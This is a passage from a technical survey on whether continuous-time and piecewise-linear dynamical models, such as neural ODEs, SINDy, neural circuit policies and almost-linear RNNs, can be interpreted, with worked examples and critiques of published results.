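| Pulses during training | What the trained model's vector field contains |
|---|---|
| −1 or +1 on each channel | four stable points |
| any value from −1 to 1 on each channel | a filled square of near-fixed points |
| −2 to 2 on one channel, −1 to 1 on the other | a filled rectangle |
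| on both channels at once, at a distance of 1 to 2 from the origin | a filled disc with a radius of about 2 |

The shapes match the values the model has to store. A pulse moves the state to the corresponding position, and the state stays there because its speed is close to zero. In the last case the training pulses came from a ring, but the attractor has no hole. This suggests that the model could also store values from inside the ring, which were absent from its training data. It did so for pulses at distances of 0.5 to 1, with an error of only 0.005, but the error rose to 0.49 beyond the edge of the disc, at distances of 2 to 4. The picture of the attractor thus matches the model's successes and failures on new inputs, which is better evidence of understanding than a simple appearance.

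However, the plot did not show that the model tended to ignore pulses smaller than 0.5. A plot of the motion between pulses shows what the model can store, but not how it responds when a pulse arrives.

It also helped that the researchers already knew what a good solution would look like. They explained the square through the motion, not through the weights of $F$ and $G$. On real or more realistic data, they used 32 to 316 state variables. In predicting the motion of a simulated walking robot, the gated neural ODE with 32 variables had a lower error (0.55) than a GRU with 316 (0.77). The neural ODE used only about a tenth as many variables, but 32 dimensions are still far too many to plot.

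### A vector field that works with only one solver

A phase portrait of the vector field explains a neural ODE's behavior only if the solver's trajectories stay close to the field's exact trajectories. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the loss depends only on the solver's outputs.

Suppose we want a model that turns 1 into −1 and −1 into 1. Take $dx/dt = -2x$, run it for one unit of time and solve it with Euler's method. The result depends on the number of steps:

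| Euler steps | Result from 1 | Result from −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| exact solution | 0.14 | −0.14 |

The model swaps the two inputs perfectly when the solver takes one step, but it fails with a better solver because both states move towards zero under the true equation. An analyst who studied the differential equation would find a single attractor at 0 and could not explain the swap, because the model that works is the discrete map $x \mapsto -x$.

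Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) found in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* that trained models can depend on their solvers in this way. They trained neural ODE classifiers on two artificial datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, using various step sizes, and then tested them with other step sizes and more accurate solvers. Models trained with large steps became much less accurate when tested with a more accurate solver. For models trained with steps below a critical size, which differed between datasets, switching to an equally or more accurate solver made no clear difference. With Euler's method, this threshold lay between 9 and 16 evaluations of the vector field on MNIST and between 17 and 33 on CIFAR-10. Solvers that adjust their step size automatically had the same problem when their error tolerance was too loose.

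Accuracy with the original solver did not reveal the problem, because it did not clearly depend on the step size. But it takes little compute to run the trained model with a more accurate solver and see whether its answers change. Ott and colleagues built this check into training and reduced the step size whenever the check showed a drop in accuracy.

They say that solver dependence "arguably poses a fatal breakdown" of the neural ODE concept. It is less serious for interpretability, because if a model fails the check, one can still analyse the discrete map that the solver produces, using the stability test for discrete updates. However, one can no longer apply theorems about differential equations, including the rule that trajectories never cross. Kim and colleagues also used Euler's method for their gated neural ODEs. Their square of stored values is fairly safe from this problem, because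 a state with zero velocity is a fixed point at any step size. The trajectories between the stored values could be more sensitive to step size.

A neural ODE can pass the check even if its phase portrait doesn't match the process behind the data. One of Ott and colleagues' artificial datasets came from a particle that moves with friction over a landscape with three valleys. Each example's class was the valley where the particle came to rest, so the true equation has three attractors. The trained neural ODE had no such attractors. It pushed examples of different classes towards different regions, and a final layer determined the class from the state at a preset time. Classifiers with planted fixed points avoid part of this problem because the designer builds in the attractors.

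### Trajectories that cannot cross

A neural ODE with one state variable can't swap 1 and −1, because its trajectories can't meet. Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019) trained one on this task in *Augmented Neural ODEs*, and it sent every input to about 0. That is the best it could do, because the trajectory that starts higher has to end higher, and the squared error is then smallest if both end at 0.

A linear output layer doesn't remove the restriction. Kidger gives the example of separating −1 and 0.5 from 0. The flow would have to carry 0 past one of the other two points, but a one-dimensional flow preserves the order of points.

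The standard two-dimensional example is a disc inside a ring, which Pacifico and colleagues also used. Dupont and colleagues proved that no two-dimensional neural ODE with a linear output layer can separate the two exactly. But training data contain only finitely many points, so the model can learn to push the disc's points through gaps between the ring's points. The resulting vector field is complicated, so the solver needs many more evaluations to follow it, and the model generalises poorly.

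Their remedy was to give the state extra variables that start at zero. With one extra variable $a$, the swap becomes easy:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\pi a, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \pi x.$$

These equations rotate the plane by half a turn in one unit of time, so (1, 0) goes to (−1, 0) and (−1, 0) goes to (1, 0). The two states follow the same circle, half a turn apart, and never meet. *On Second Order Behaviour in Augmented Neural ODEs* (2020) explains that one trajectory may follow another's path at a different time, provided they don't cross at an angle.

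The extra variables also improved results on images. Dupont and colleagues compared models with equal numbers of parameters and found that the extra variables raised test accuracy from 96.4% to 98.2% on MNIST and from 53.7% to 60.6% on CIFAR-10. The augmented model needed about 50 evaluations of the vector field, instead of 100, to reach the same loss on CIFAR-10.

Adding variables makes a neural ODE harder to plot but simplifies its motion. A two-dimensional model is harder to draw with one extra variable, and with two it can't be drawn in full. If we plot only the original two variables, trajectories can appear to cross, and a single point may need several arrows. But saying that the flow lifts the disc out of the plane and then separates it is a better explanation than a detailed map of a flow that squeezes between data points. The loss of plots matters mainly for small models. An MNIST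 image has 784 pixels, which is already too many dimensions to plot before ten extra channels of the same size bring the state to 8,624 numbers.

Some designers instead let the vector field change with time, so the model no longer has a single phase portrait. *Dissecting Neural ODEs* (2020) points out that in two or more dimensions, trajectories can then pass through the same point at different times, and concludes that such models can separate a disc from a ring without extra variables. This can be true only of points sampled from the disc and ring, because the proof by Dupont and colleagues also covers vector fields that depend on time.

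A comparison with deep networks should consider what each model can do. According to Sander and colleagues, neural ODEs could not compete with residual networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as of 2022. The best results they knew of only matched ResNet-18, a small residual network. Those neural ODEs used the same weights at every depth, which makes a single phase portrait possible.

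### Nineteen neurons that steer a car

The best-known claim that a continuous-time network is interpretable concerns a much more practical task. Hasani (2020), in *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, describes liquid time-constant networks, which he and his colleagues based on models of the nervous systems of small animals. In a common form of the equation, a neuron with activity $x$ obeys

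$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\left(\frac{1}{\tau} + f\right)x + fA,$$

where $f$ is a positive signal that depends on the input and the other neurons, and $A$ is a constant. A stronger signal makes the neuron respond faster and also moves its resting state towards $A$. With $\tau = A = 1$, a signal of 0.1 gives a time constant of 0.91 and a resting state of 0.09. A signal of 9 gives a time constant of 0.1 and a resting state of 0.9. The gates of Kim and colleagues, by contrast, change the speed without moving the fixed points for a given input.

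In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues used these neurons to keep a car in its lane. A neural circuit policy is a sparse network of liquid neurons whose wiring loosely follows the nervous system of *C. elegans*. Theirs had 19 neurons and 253 connections, and turned 32 input features into steering commands. In MIT CSAIL's news release about the work, *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, Hasani claims that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified".

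The 32 features come from a convolutional network that processes the camera image. The whole system has 75,000 trainable parameters. Even at ten parameters each, the 253 connections would account for less than 4% of the total. The team trained both parts together to reproduce human steering, so steering errors also shaped the features, although one of the researchers told MIT CSAIL that the convolutional network has nothing to do with the actual steering. Someone who understands all 19 neurons can explain how the features lead to a steering command, but they would also have to understand the convolutional network to explain why the car turned at a particular shadow.

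As part of their evidence on interpretability, the researchers plotted each neuron's activity against the steering output and looked for the main directions of variation in the network's activity. For these plots, they compared 13 cells of the neural circuit policy with 64 cells of an LSTM network. Fewer cells are easier to look through, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of liquid neurons from the benefit of having fewer cells.

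They also used saliency maps to find which parts of the image mattered to the system. According to the release, it attended to the curbside and the horizon. The section on these maps in Hasani's thesis is about the convolutional layers, so the maps provide evidence about the image-processing part, not the 19 neurons. The researchers also measured how much the maps changed when they added noise to the camera images. This tests robustness, which matters for a car but is not the same as being understandable. Hasani defines interpretability broadly enough to include robustness, as a method for investigating whether a system achieves goals such as causality, fairness, robustness and trust. Under that definition, a network could score well even if nobody could explain what any of its neurons does.

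### Do the neurons match recognisable behaviours?

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) made a more direct comparison in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*. They trained several kinds of small network with similar numbers of cells to control a pendulum, a simulated running robot and a simulated car. Two of the researchers, Hasani and Daniela Rus, had also worked on the original neural circuit policy, so the test was not independent.

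For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from known facts about the world, such as the pendulum's angle and speed. Each path through the tree is a short rule, such as "the angle is positive and the speed is below some threshold". They treated these rules as the behaviours the neurons might represent.

One of their measures, the mutual information gap, compares how much the two most informative neurons for each rule reveal about whether that rule applies, after correcting for overlapping rules. A large gap means that one neuron indicates the behaviour much better than any other. They also counted the paths per neuron, because an earlier study with human readers had found that the size of an explanation affects how long people take to respond to it and how satisfied they are with it.

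| Network | Gap, running robot | Paths, running robot | Gap, car | Paths, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.18 | 5.66 | 0.14 | 4.88 |
| GRU | 0.18 | 5.78 | 0.16 | 3.88 |
| LSTM | 0.15 | 5.62 | 0.20 | 4.25 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.19 | 6.00 | 0.16 | 5.25 |
| CfC | 0.16 | 5.94 | 0.14 | 5.50 |
| Neural circuit policy | 0.22 | 3.94 | 0.39 | 4.12 |

The neural circuit policy has the largest gap in both tasks and by far the fewest paths on the running robot. On the car, the GRU network has slightly fewer paths and slightly shorter rules.

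Some neurons had roles that are easy to describe. In the policy for the running robot, one neuron's activity rose and fell with the phases of the stride. Another was most active when the robot was about to trip or flip forward. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring such neurons to detect failures. The trees show when a neuron is active, but not how its activity affects the controls. Finding that out would require changing the neuron's activity and watching the robot.

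The scores also have weaknesses. The researchers recruited no new human readers, and they calculated both the gap and the number of paths from the same trees, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation. On the pendulum, their other two scores were only weakly related to the size of the explanations. Each rule describes a single moment, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so the method can't show how a network uses its memory, which is a strange omission in a test of dynamical models.

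Even so, the table gives some evidence that continuous time doesn't make neurons easier to describe. ODE-RNN and CfC are both continuous-time designs, and CfC comes from the same line of research as liquid networks. Yet they have the most paths per neuron in both tasks, more than even the feed-forward network, although on the running robot the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The neural circuit policy's good scores more likely come from its sparse, layered wiring, which a designer could also give to a network that updates in discrete steps.

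## Can a model be built so that its equations can be read?

Some researchers restrict the form of a model's equations, because plotting the motion of a small neural ODE does not make its weights readable. One option is to build the equations from only a few familiar terms, such as products of the state variables, so that people can read them. Another is to keep a neural network but make it exactly linear within each of a small number of regions, so that people can solve for its fixed points instead of searching for them.

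### Choosing terms from a library

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, usually called SINDy. The method assumes that the true equations contain only a few terms. It works as follows:

1. Record the state at many moments and estimate its rate of change at each one. Differentiating a recording amplifies noise, so the estimate may need smoothing.
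2. Write down a library of candidate terms, such as $1$, $x$, $y$, $xy$, $x^2$ and $\sin x$, and calculate each of them for every recorded state.
3. For each state variable, use least squares to find the weighted sum of candidate terms that best matches its rate of change.
4. Set every coefficient below a chosen cutoff to zero, refit the remaining ones, and repeat until the same terms survive each round.

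The cutoff determines how short the equations are. Brunton and colleagues recommend comparing several cutoffs on held-out data and choosing the one at which adding more terms would barely improve the fit.

Their main test was the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection in the atmosphere:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z.$$

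With the usual parameter values, the Lorenz system is chaotic, so nearby trajectories separate exponentially while staying within a bounded region. SINDy's library of candidate terms contained all products of the variables up to fifth order. There are 56 of these, counting the constant, so the three equations had 168 possible coefficients, of which only seven should be nonzero. SINDy found the right terms, with coefficients within 0.03% of the true values. It also found the right terms when the derivatives had a large amount of added noise.

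The result is impressive, but the conditions were very favourable. The researchers simulated the data from a short equation, recorded all of its variables, and used a library that contained every term they needed.

### When the library or the coordinates are wrong

The one-unit memory shows what happens without the right term. If the library includes $\tanh(2x)$, SINDy can recover $dx/dt = -x + \tanh(2x)$ exactly. It isn't enough to include $\tanh(x)$, because the method adjusts only the coefficients in front of the terms and can't change the 2 inside the function. With only $x$ and $x^3$, and data spread evenly between −1 and 1, least squares gives about

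$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.73x - 0.85x^3.$$

This equation is even simpler to work with than the original, and its fixed points, 0 and ±0.93, are nearly right. But at $x = 3$ it gives a rate of change of about −21 instead of −2. It also suggests that a cubic force restrains the unit, when the real unit has a constant decay rate and a saturating output. A reader could not detect either problem by looking at the equation alone.

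Including every possible term in the library can cause problems. Brunton and colleagues recovered a linear system with three variables using terms up to second or third order, but the method became unreliable when they added fourth- and fifth-order terms. Along a decaying trajectory, combinations of the higher powers can resemble decay at a different rate. Brunton and colleagues suggest starting with a small library and enlarging it gradually.

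The equations found also depend on which states were recorded. Brunton and colleagues reduced a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder from 292,500 numbers per state to three coordinates: two for the main patterns in the swirling wake ($x$ and $y$) and one for a shift in the average flow ($z$). In the accepted model of this flow, the equation for $x$ contains the term $Axz$, where $A$ is a constant, and $z$ adjusts quickly towards $x^2 + y^2$. Once the wake has settled, $Axz$ is almost indistinguishable from $Ax(x^2 + y^2)$. SINDy found quadratic equations when the data included the approach to the settled wake, and cubic equations in $x$ and $y$ alone when it didn't. Both versions are short and describe the settled wake, but the cubic one leaves out the mechanism, which works through the shift in the average flow.

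According to Brunton and colleagues, fluid dynamicists took about 15 years to work out how cubic behaviour could arise from fluid equations with only quadratic terms. The third coordinate came from that research, not the algorithm.

Even a correct model can lose its simplicity in unsuitable coordinates. The equations for $S$ and $I$ in the SIR model have three terms in total. Suppose that someone instead records $p = S + I$ and $q = S - I$. The same epidemic then obeys

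$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\gamma}{2}(p - q), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = -\frac{\beta}{2}(p^2 - q^2) + \frac{\gamma}{2}(p - q).$$

There are now six terms, and none is recognisable as infection or recovery. Mixing many variables together can turn an equation with few terms into one with thousands.

Polynomial neural ODEs, a design from 2022, avoid some of these choices. Their vector field is a neural network that uses only weighted sums and multiplications, so one can expand the trained network into an ordinary polynomial. The designer sets a maximum degree instead of listing candidate terms, and can train the model on trajectories without first estimating derivatives. But the expansion is readable only if most of its coefficients are close to zero. Like a polynomial library, a polynomial network also can't represent the one-unit memory exactly, because no polynomial equals $\tanh(2x)$.

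### Solving a network one region at a time

A piecewise-linear recurrent network relies on the function $\max(0, z)$, known as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a network with one unit:

$$z_{t+1} = 0.5z_t - \max(0, z_t) + 1.$$

If $z$ is positive, the rule is $z_{t+1} = -0.5z_t + 1$, which has a fixed point at 2/3. The rule applies there because 2/3 is positive, and the fixed point is stable because the multiplier, −0.5, has an absolute value less than 1. If $z$ is negative or zero, the rule is $z_{t+1} = 0.5z_t + 1$, whose fixed point would be 2. But this rule doesn't apply at 2, so 2 is not a fixed point of the unit. Negative states still move towards 2 until they cross zero, where the first rule starts to apply. From −4, the unit goes to −1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, and then converges to 2/3.

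The same procedure works for a network of $M$ units with the update

$$z_{t+1} = Az_t + W\max(0, z_t) + h,$$

where $A$ and $W$ are matrices of weights and $h$ is a list of constants. Each pattern of positive and non-positive units defines a region. If $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each positive unit and a 0 for each of the others, the region's only candidate for a fixed point is normally

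$$z^* = (I - A - WD)^{-1}h.$$

A candidate fixed point is genuine if the signs of its entries match $D$. The linear rule is exact throughout its region, unlike the linear approximations around a sentiment network's fixed points, and checking every region finds every fixed point.

Cycles can be found in the same way. Changing the numbers in the one-unit network gives

$$z_{t+1} = 2z_t - 4\max(0, z_t) + 0.5.$$

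A cycle that alternates between the negative and positive regions must satisfy $z = -2(2z + 0.5) + 0.5$, where $z$ is its negative point, so its two points are −0.1 and 0.3. This cycle and the two fixed points, −0.5 and 1/6, are all unstable. Each step doubles the distance between two nearby states in the same region, but a state that starts between −0.5 and 0.5 stays in that interval. The network is therefore chaotic, and its Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate, is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

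We can also record only which region the state is in at each step, which turns a trajectory into a string such as LRRLR. Each additional label halves the interval in which the trajectory could have started, so ten labels still locate the starting state to within about 0.001. Mathematicians use these strings, called symbolic codes, to count cycles and study chaos. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) lists simpler uses, such as measuring how long a model stays in each region and how often it switches.

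### Networks that are almost linear

A network with 20 ReLU units can have about a million regions, and one with 100 can have about $10^{30}$. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of regions in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* by applying the ReLU function to only $P$ of the $M$ units and leaving the rest linear. Such a network has at most $2^P$ regions, however many linear units it has.

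They trained the model to reconstruct chaotic systems from recordings. For the Lorenz system, two ReLU units were enough to capture the overall structure of the attractor, and the trajectory used three of the four possible regions. Each of the attractor's two lobes has a region with an unstable fixed point from which trajectories spiral outwards, and the region between the lobes contains a saddle that sends them to one side or the other. For the Rössler system, which has only one nonlinear term, one ReLU unit and two regions were enough.

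These models closely match minimal piecewise-linear versions that other researchers had constructed by hand. Across 20 training runs, their fixed points were in almost the same places and the possible transitions between regions were identical. Ordinary piecewise-linear networks divided the attractors differently from run to run. The consistency is useful evidence because, if several runs produce different explanations, a reader can't tell which features belong to the system and which to the training run.

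Brenner and colleagues also compared larger models with other methods. For the Lorenz system, they reported these median scores, where lower is better:

| Method | Mismatch in attractor shape | Mismatch in frequencies | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINDy | 0.24 | 0.091 | 30 |
| Shallow piecewise-linear network | 0.26 | 0.090 | 365 |
| Almost-linear network | 0.34 | 0.081 | 360 |
| LSTM | 0.46 | 0.11 | 1,188 |
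| Reservoir computer | 0.52 | 0.19 | 603 |
| Neural ODE | 0.63 | 0.15 | 353 |

The readable methods are at least as accurate here, and SINDy reproduces the attractor's shape best while using the fewest parameters. But its library is perfectly suited to the true Lorenz equations. Brenner and colleagues point out that equations people can read may still be hard to analyse. The Lorenz equations fit on one line, but reading them doesn't reveal the two spirals and the saddle, which the three-region model makes explicit.

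The smallest almost-linear networks reproduce a system's structure but not its exact shape or timing. For the Rössler system, the shape became almost perfect with 10 ReLU units. Ten units allow 1,024 regions, but in a similar model the trajectory passed through only 45, and four of those covered 80% of the data. An analyst can therefore concentrate on a few regions, but this ignores some of the detail.

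The method also worked on a recording of a human heartbeat. A network with 100 units, two of them ReLUs, reproduced the signal using three regions. Two regions corresponded to rising and falling activity, and the third to the Q wave, a small dip before the main spike. The network's largest Lyapunov exponent was 1.96 per second, close to the reference value of 2.19.

Brain scans were harder to model. With two ReLU units, the network couldn't reproduce the long-term activity, so Brenner and colleagues reset it to the recorded data every seven time steps. Its four regions then often matched the stages of the subjects' tasks, with an average classification accuracy of 78%. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to confirm that a model fitted to real data has the fewest possible regions, or whether such a small number will usually be enough.

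### Removing regions after training

Brenner and colleagues train a small model directly. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, found that this often fails when a system has more fixed points, even if a small model could in principle reproduce the system. They also derived a minimum model size. A region normally contains at most one fixed point, so a model that reproduces $Q$ of them, each in a region that the trajectory visits, needs at least $Q$ regions. Since $P$ ReLU units make at most $2^P$ regions, $P$ must be at least $\log_2 Q$, rounded up. A piecewise-linear version of the one-unit memory with all three fixed points would therefore need at least three regions and two ReLU units.

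They first train a model with 10 ReLU units and solve for its fixed points. They then consider replacing ReLU units with linear ones, which merges neighbouring regions, and reject any replacement that would merge two regions with different fixed points. Finally, they retrain the reduced model, starting from the original model's weights and gradually making the chosen units linear.

The tests included chaotic Chua systems, whose trajectories spiral around several centres called scrolls, and a four-winged chaotic system known as Dadras. They also included memories of two and three bits. This table gives the share of attempts that produced a minimal working model:

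| Task | Direct training | Reduction and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 23% | 82% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls | 3% | 49% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras | 0% | 15% |
| Two-bit memory | 48% | 92% |
| Three-bit memory | 29% | 78% |

The improvement was large on most tasks, but success was still rare for the two hardest chaotic systems. Only 22% of the fixed points in the Dadras models were close to their true positions, although the models had few regions. Merging regions also made the models somewhat less accurate than the large models they came from.

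Tamura and Tanaka measured simplicity by counting the regions a trajectory visits. This count is objective, but it is a poor guide to how well a person understands the result. The reduced model also may not explain the large one, because retraining can change which regions lead to which. The switching linear models of Smith and colleagues had the same problem.

### Two parameters and two thousand data points

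Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, simplified a model that continues recordings of systems it has never seen. Such a "zero-shot" model gets a stretch of the recording, called the context, and has to reproduce the system's long-term behaviour without further training. Their starting point, DynaMix, combines several almost-linear networks and has about 10,000 parameters. They removed or linearised one component after another until only two parameters were left. Requiring the model to reproduce a noise-free context exactly leaves one, $\alpha$:

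$$z_{t+1} = c_{s+1} + \alpha(z_t - c_s).$$

Here $c_s$ is the context point nearest to the current state and $c_{s+1}$ is the point that followed it in the recording. The model, called DynaBase, predicts the next state by taking $c_{s+1}$ and adding $\alpha$ times the current state's distance from $c_s$.

Suppose the context alternates between −1 and 1, and the model starts at −0.8, which is 0.2 away from the nearest point. If $\alpha$ is 0, the state jumps to 1 and then copies the context forever. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the error halves at each step. If $\alpha$ is 1, the error stays at 0.2, and if $\alpha$ is 1.1, it grows by 10% per step. With $\alpha$ at 1.1, the state is 0.11 after 18 steps, when it should be near −1. The nearest context point is now 1, so the model continues from there and the pattern breaks. Repeated growth and switching can produce chaos, which Hemmer and colleagues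 proved cannot happen when $\alpha = 0$.

DynaBase was given 2,000 context points from each of 54 chaotic systems and generated 10,000 further steps for each. It generally did better than much larger models, including DynaMix and networks trained separately on each system. The best value of $\alpha$ depended on the goal. Fitting the next step gave mostly values below 1, which rule out chaos, so a model can have a low prediction error and still have the wrong kind of dynamics. Fitting the long-term shape of the attractor gave a median of about 1.01. The model's largest Lyapunov exponents then had a correlation of about 0.90 with the true ones, compared with 0.18 when fitting the next step.

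"Interpretable" here means that the researchers could derive what each value of $\alpha$ does. They didn't measure interpretability separately, but theorems about a model's behaviour are arguably better evidence than a score. However, the formula is short partly because the information is in the context. Each context point with a successor has its own region, so a context of 2,000 points gives up to 1,999 regions. We can explain a particular DynaBase prediction by looking up the point it used, which is easy but explains the recorded system no better than the recording does. Hemmer and colleagues describe the model mainly as a research tool for studying how larger forecasting models work.

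### What readable equations cost

On simulated systems with three variables, readable models can match or outperform less readable ones, so making a model readable reduces accuracy less than people often assume. Real data are harder to model this way. Brenner (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Dynamical Systems Models from Multimodal Empirical Time Series*, writes that automated regression methods in the tradition of classical model building "largely fail on real-world data" because of problems such as chaos, noise and unmeasured variables. He develops a competing approach, but the Lorenz tests don't contradict him, since they avoid most of these problems.

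A SINDy library also grows quickly with the number of variables. With terms up to fifth order, it has 56 terms for three variables, 3,003 for ten and about 97 million for a hundred. Brunton and colleagues therefore compress high-dimensional data into a few coordinates first, which helps only if the system stays close to a low-dimensional set of states. Readers then have to understand the coordinates before they can understand the equations.

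Piecewise-linear networks don't need a library, but they need either many units or many regions. *Tractable Dendritic RNNs for Reconstructing Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* makes each unit more flexible so that the network can have fewer of them. Brenner and colleagues object that networks of this kind usually still have very many regions. Their own heartbeat model has only three, but the rule in each is a 100-by-100 matrix. Someone can solve that rule and calculate its eigenvalues, but can't read it term by term.

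Counting regions is also a poor way to describe a system made of independent parts. A ten-bit memory built from ten copies of the one-unit memory has $3^{10}$, or 59,049, fixed points, and a piecewise-linear model that kept all of them would need at least as many regions. A reader would learn more from one sentence saying that the system consists of ten separate memories than from a complete map of its regions.

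This problem would be severe for language, where a model must track many facts that can occur in almost any combination. A state of only 1,000 numbers would need a library of about half a million terms per equation just to include every product of two variables. Nobody knows of a short equation for language that a method could recover. Even the readable classifier that imitated a sentiment network needed separate weights for every word.

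More encouragingly, Brenner and Koppe (2026) found in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* that networks with few nonlinear units often did as well as fully nonlinear ones, or better, when data were scarce or when the task involved switching between linear rules. Some sequence tasks may therefore need much less nonlinearity than their usual models contain. But limiting the nonlinear units only limits the number of regions, and a language model would still need a way to store its vocabulary and facts.

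## Does a model that fits the data have the right dynamics?

The models of the Lorenz system were easy to check because its true equations are known. Researchers who fit a model to recorded neurons don't have the brain's equations to compare it with, so they usually check how well it reproduces the recording. They then analyse the model's fixed points in the hope that the brain has similar ones. But a good fit doesn't show that the brain has them, because circuits with different mechanisms can produce the same recording, as the self-exciting unit and the mutually inhibiting pair did.

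When a network is trained on a task rather than fitted to data, its phase portrait follows from its weights, and there is no unknown system whose dynamics it has to match. But if ten networks solve the same task in ten different ways, we learn little from analyzing one of them about the task or how a brain might perform it.

### Recovering a known attractor

One way to test a fitting method is to apply it to simulated neural activity with known dynamics. In *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, Sedler, Versteeg and Pandarinath simulated the Arneodo system, a mildly chaotic system with three variables. They converted its state into the firing rates of 10 simulated neurons, using a random linear map followed by an exponential function to keep the rates positive. They drew random spike counts from these rates, split the counts into 1,600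 segments of 70 time steps, and kept a fifth of the segments for testing.

The models were sequential autoencoders, in which an encoder sets the starting state and a readout converts each state into firing rates. They differed mainly in their dynamics, which some modeled with a GRU and others with a neural ODE with one hidden layer of 128 units.

The researchers first measured how closely each model's firing rates matched the true ones. They also introduced a second measure, state $R^2$, which looks for motion in the model that the true system lacks. If $z_t$ is the true state and $\hat z_t$ the model's state, with mean $m$, then

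$$\text{state } R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_{A,b}\sum_t \lVert \hat z_t - (A z_t + b)\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert \hat z_t - m\rVert^2}.$$

The matrix $A$ and the shift $b$ allow for harmless changes of coordinates, such as a rotation. Suppose the true state is a single number, and the model's state consists of a copy of that number and an unrelated oscillation of equal variance. If the readout ignores the oscillation, the model can match the firing rates perfectly, but state $R^2$ is only 0.5.

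On the Arneodo data, the neural ODE with three state variables reached a state $R^2$ of 0.94, while the best GRU model, with 50 state variables, reached 0.69. GRU models needed 10 variables to reproduce the firing rates as well as the three-variable neural ODE did. The large GRU models therefore reproduced the activity well, but linear functions of the true state left about 30% of the variation in their states unexplained.

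A low score doesn't prove that a model has the wrong attractors, because a faithful but nonlinearly distorted copy of the true state would also score lower, so Sedler and colleagues also compared fixed points. The large GRU models had the right number of fixed points near the data, but these points had many extra attracting directions. The encoder could therefore place a starting state far from the attractor, and the state would then move inwards, leaving long tails in the plots that the true system doesn't have. The small neural ODE's eigenvalues matched the true ones much better. Neural ODEs also did better on the Lorenz and Rössler systems, and on simulated recordings of 100 neurons driven by systems with up to 10 variables.

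Two of the failures affected neural ODEs too. Every model struggled with the central fixed point of the Lorenz system, which few trajectories come near, and missed a Rössler fixed point far from all the trajectories. No architecture can reliably recover the dynamics in regions the data don't cover. The other failure concerns choosing the model size. With real neurons, nobody can calculate state $R^2$, so a researcher has to choose the number of variables by how well the model predicts spikes. For the Arneodo and Rössler systems, prediction accuracy levelled off at three variables, the correct number. For the Lorenz system, neural ODEs with five or ten variables predicted the spikes noticeably better than those with three, so a researcher using this method would choose too many.

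### What the neural ODE contributed

When Sedler and colleagues tested which parts of the neural ODE mattered, they found that continuous time was not particularly important to these results. A version that used Euler's method with fixed time steps, and so amounted to a residual network with the same layer at every step, worked about as well.

They removed one component at a time from this version and measured the accuracy of the firing rates on the Arneodo data. Accuracy fell sharply when they replaced the two-layer network that computes the vector field with the simpler update of a plain recurrent network. It fell about as much when they kept the two-layer network but had it predict the next state directly, instead of a change to add to the current state. Training on gradually longer stretches of each segment made only a small difference.

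The hidden layer helps because it allows a more complicated rule without adding state variables. A GRU with three units has three state variables and few weights, so it needs more units to express a complicated rule, and each new unit adds a state variable. Adding the old state helps because a smoothly changing system's state is always close to its previous value. A model that updates in discrete steps can have both features. It would also train faster, since the continuous-time version took about four times as long to train as the GRU models.

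### State variables that the neurons never show

All these models used a simple readout that matched how the researchers had generated the spikes. In *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery*, Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023) made the link between state and neurons harder to learn. They simulated the Arneodo system again, but gave each of 12 neurons its own S-shaped response, from almost linear to almost a step. All the fitted models had neural ODE dynamics and differed mainly in their readouts.

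With three state variables, the state $R^2$ was 0.70 for a linear readout, 0.89 for an ordinary neural network, and 0.93 for the best readout, a network designed to be injective, which means that different states always produce different firing rates. The linear model had three fixed points in roughly the right places but did not reproduce the rotation around the central one. The injective network's advantage over the ordinary one was small at three variables but became large when the models had more variables than the true system, because the ordinary network's score fell quickly while the injective one's stayed high.

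If a model's readout isn't injective, the model can have state variables that don't directly affect the predicted activity. In a test where the true link between state and activity was linear, models with a linear readout and ten state variables used only about four of them to produce firing rates. The other six or so could still influence how those four changed, because the vector field depends on the whole state. Training can therefore use them to improve the fit, and an analyst would find dynamics that have no counterpart in the system.

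Versteeg and colleagues also point out that a model can easily score well on state $R^2$ while leaving out some of the true variables. A model that copies one of the three variables and ignores the other two gets a perfect score. The measure is therefore useful only for models that also reproduce the firing rates well.

They then fitted their model to 137 neurons of a monkey making reaching movements and used it to predict the spikes of 35 others. With 10 state variables it scored 0.333 bits per spike, against 0.287 for a model with a linear readout and 25 variables. A recurrent model with 100 variables scored higher than both. The true dynamics of the neurons weren't known, so the researchers used the small number of variables as their main evidence of interpretability. Having few variables makes the model easier to analyse, but it isn't evidence that the monkey's neurons have the same fixed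 points as the model.

In 2025, Versteeg and others released the Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark, a shared set of such tests with simulated datasets and measures of model quality.

### Neurons that nobody recorded

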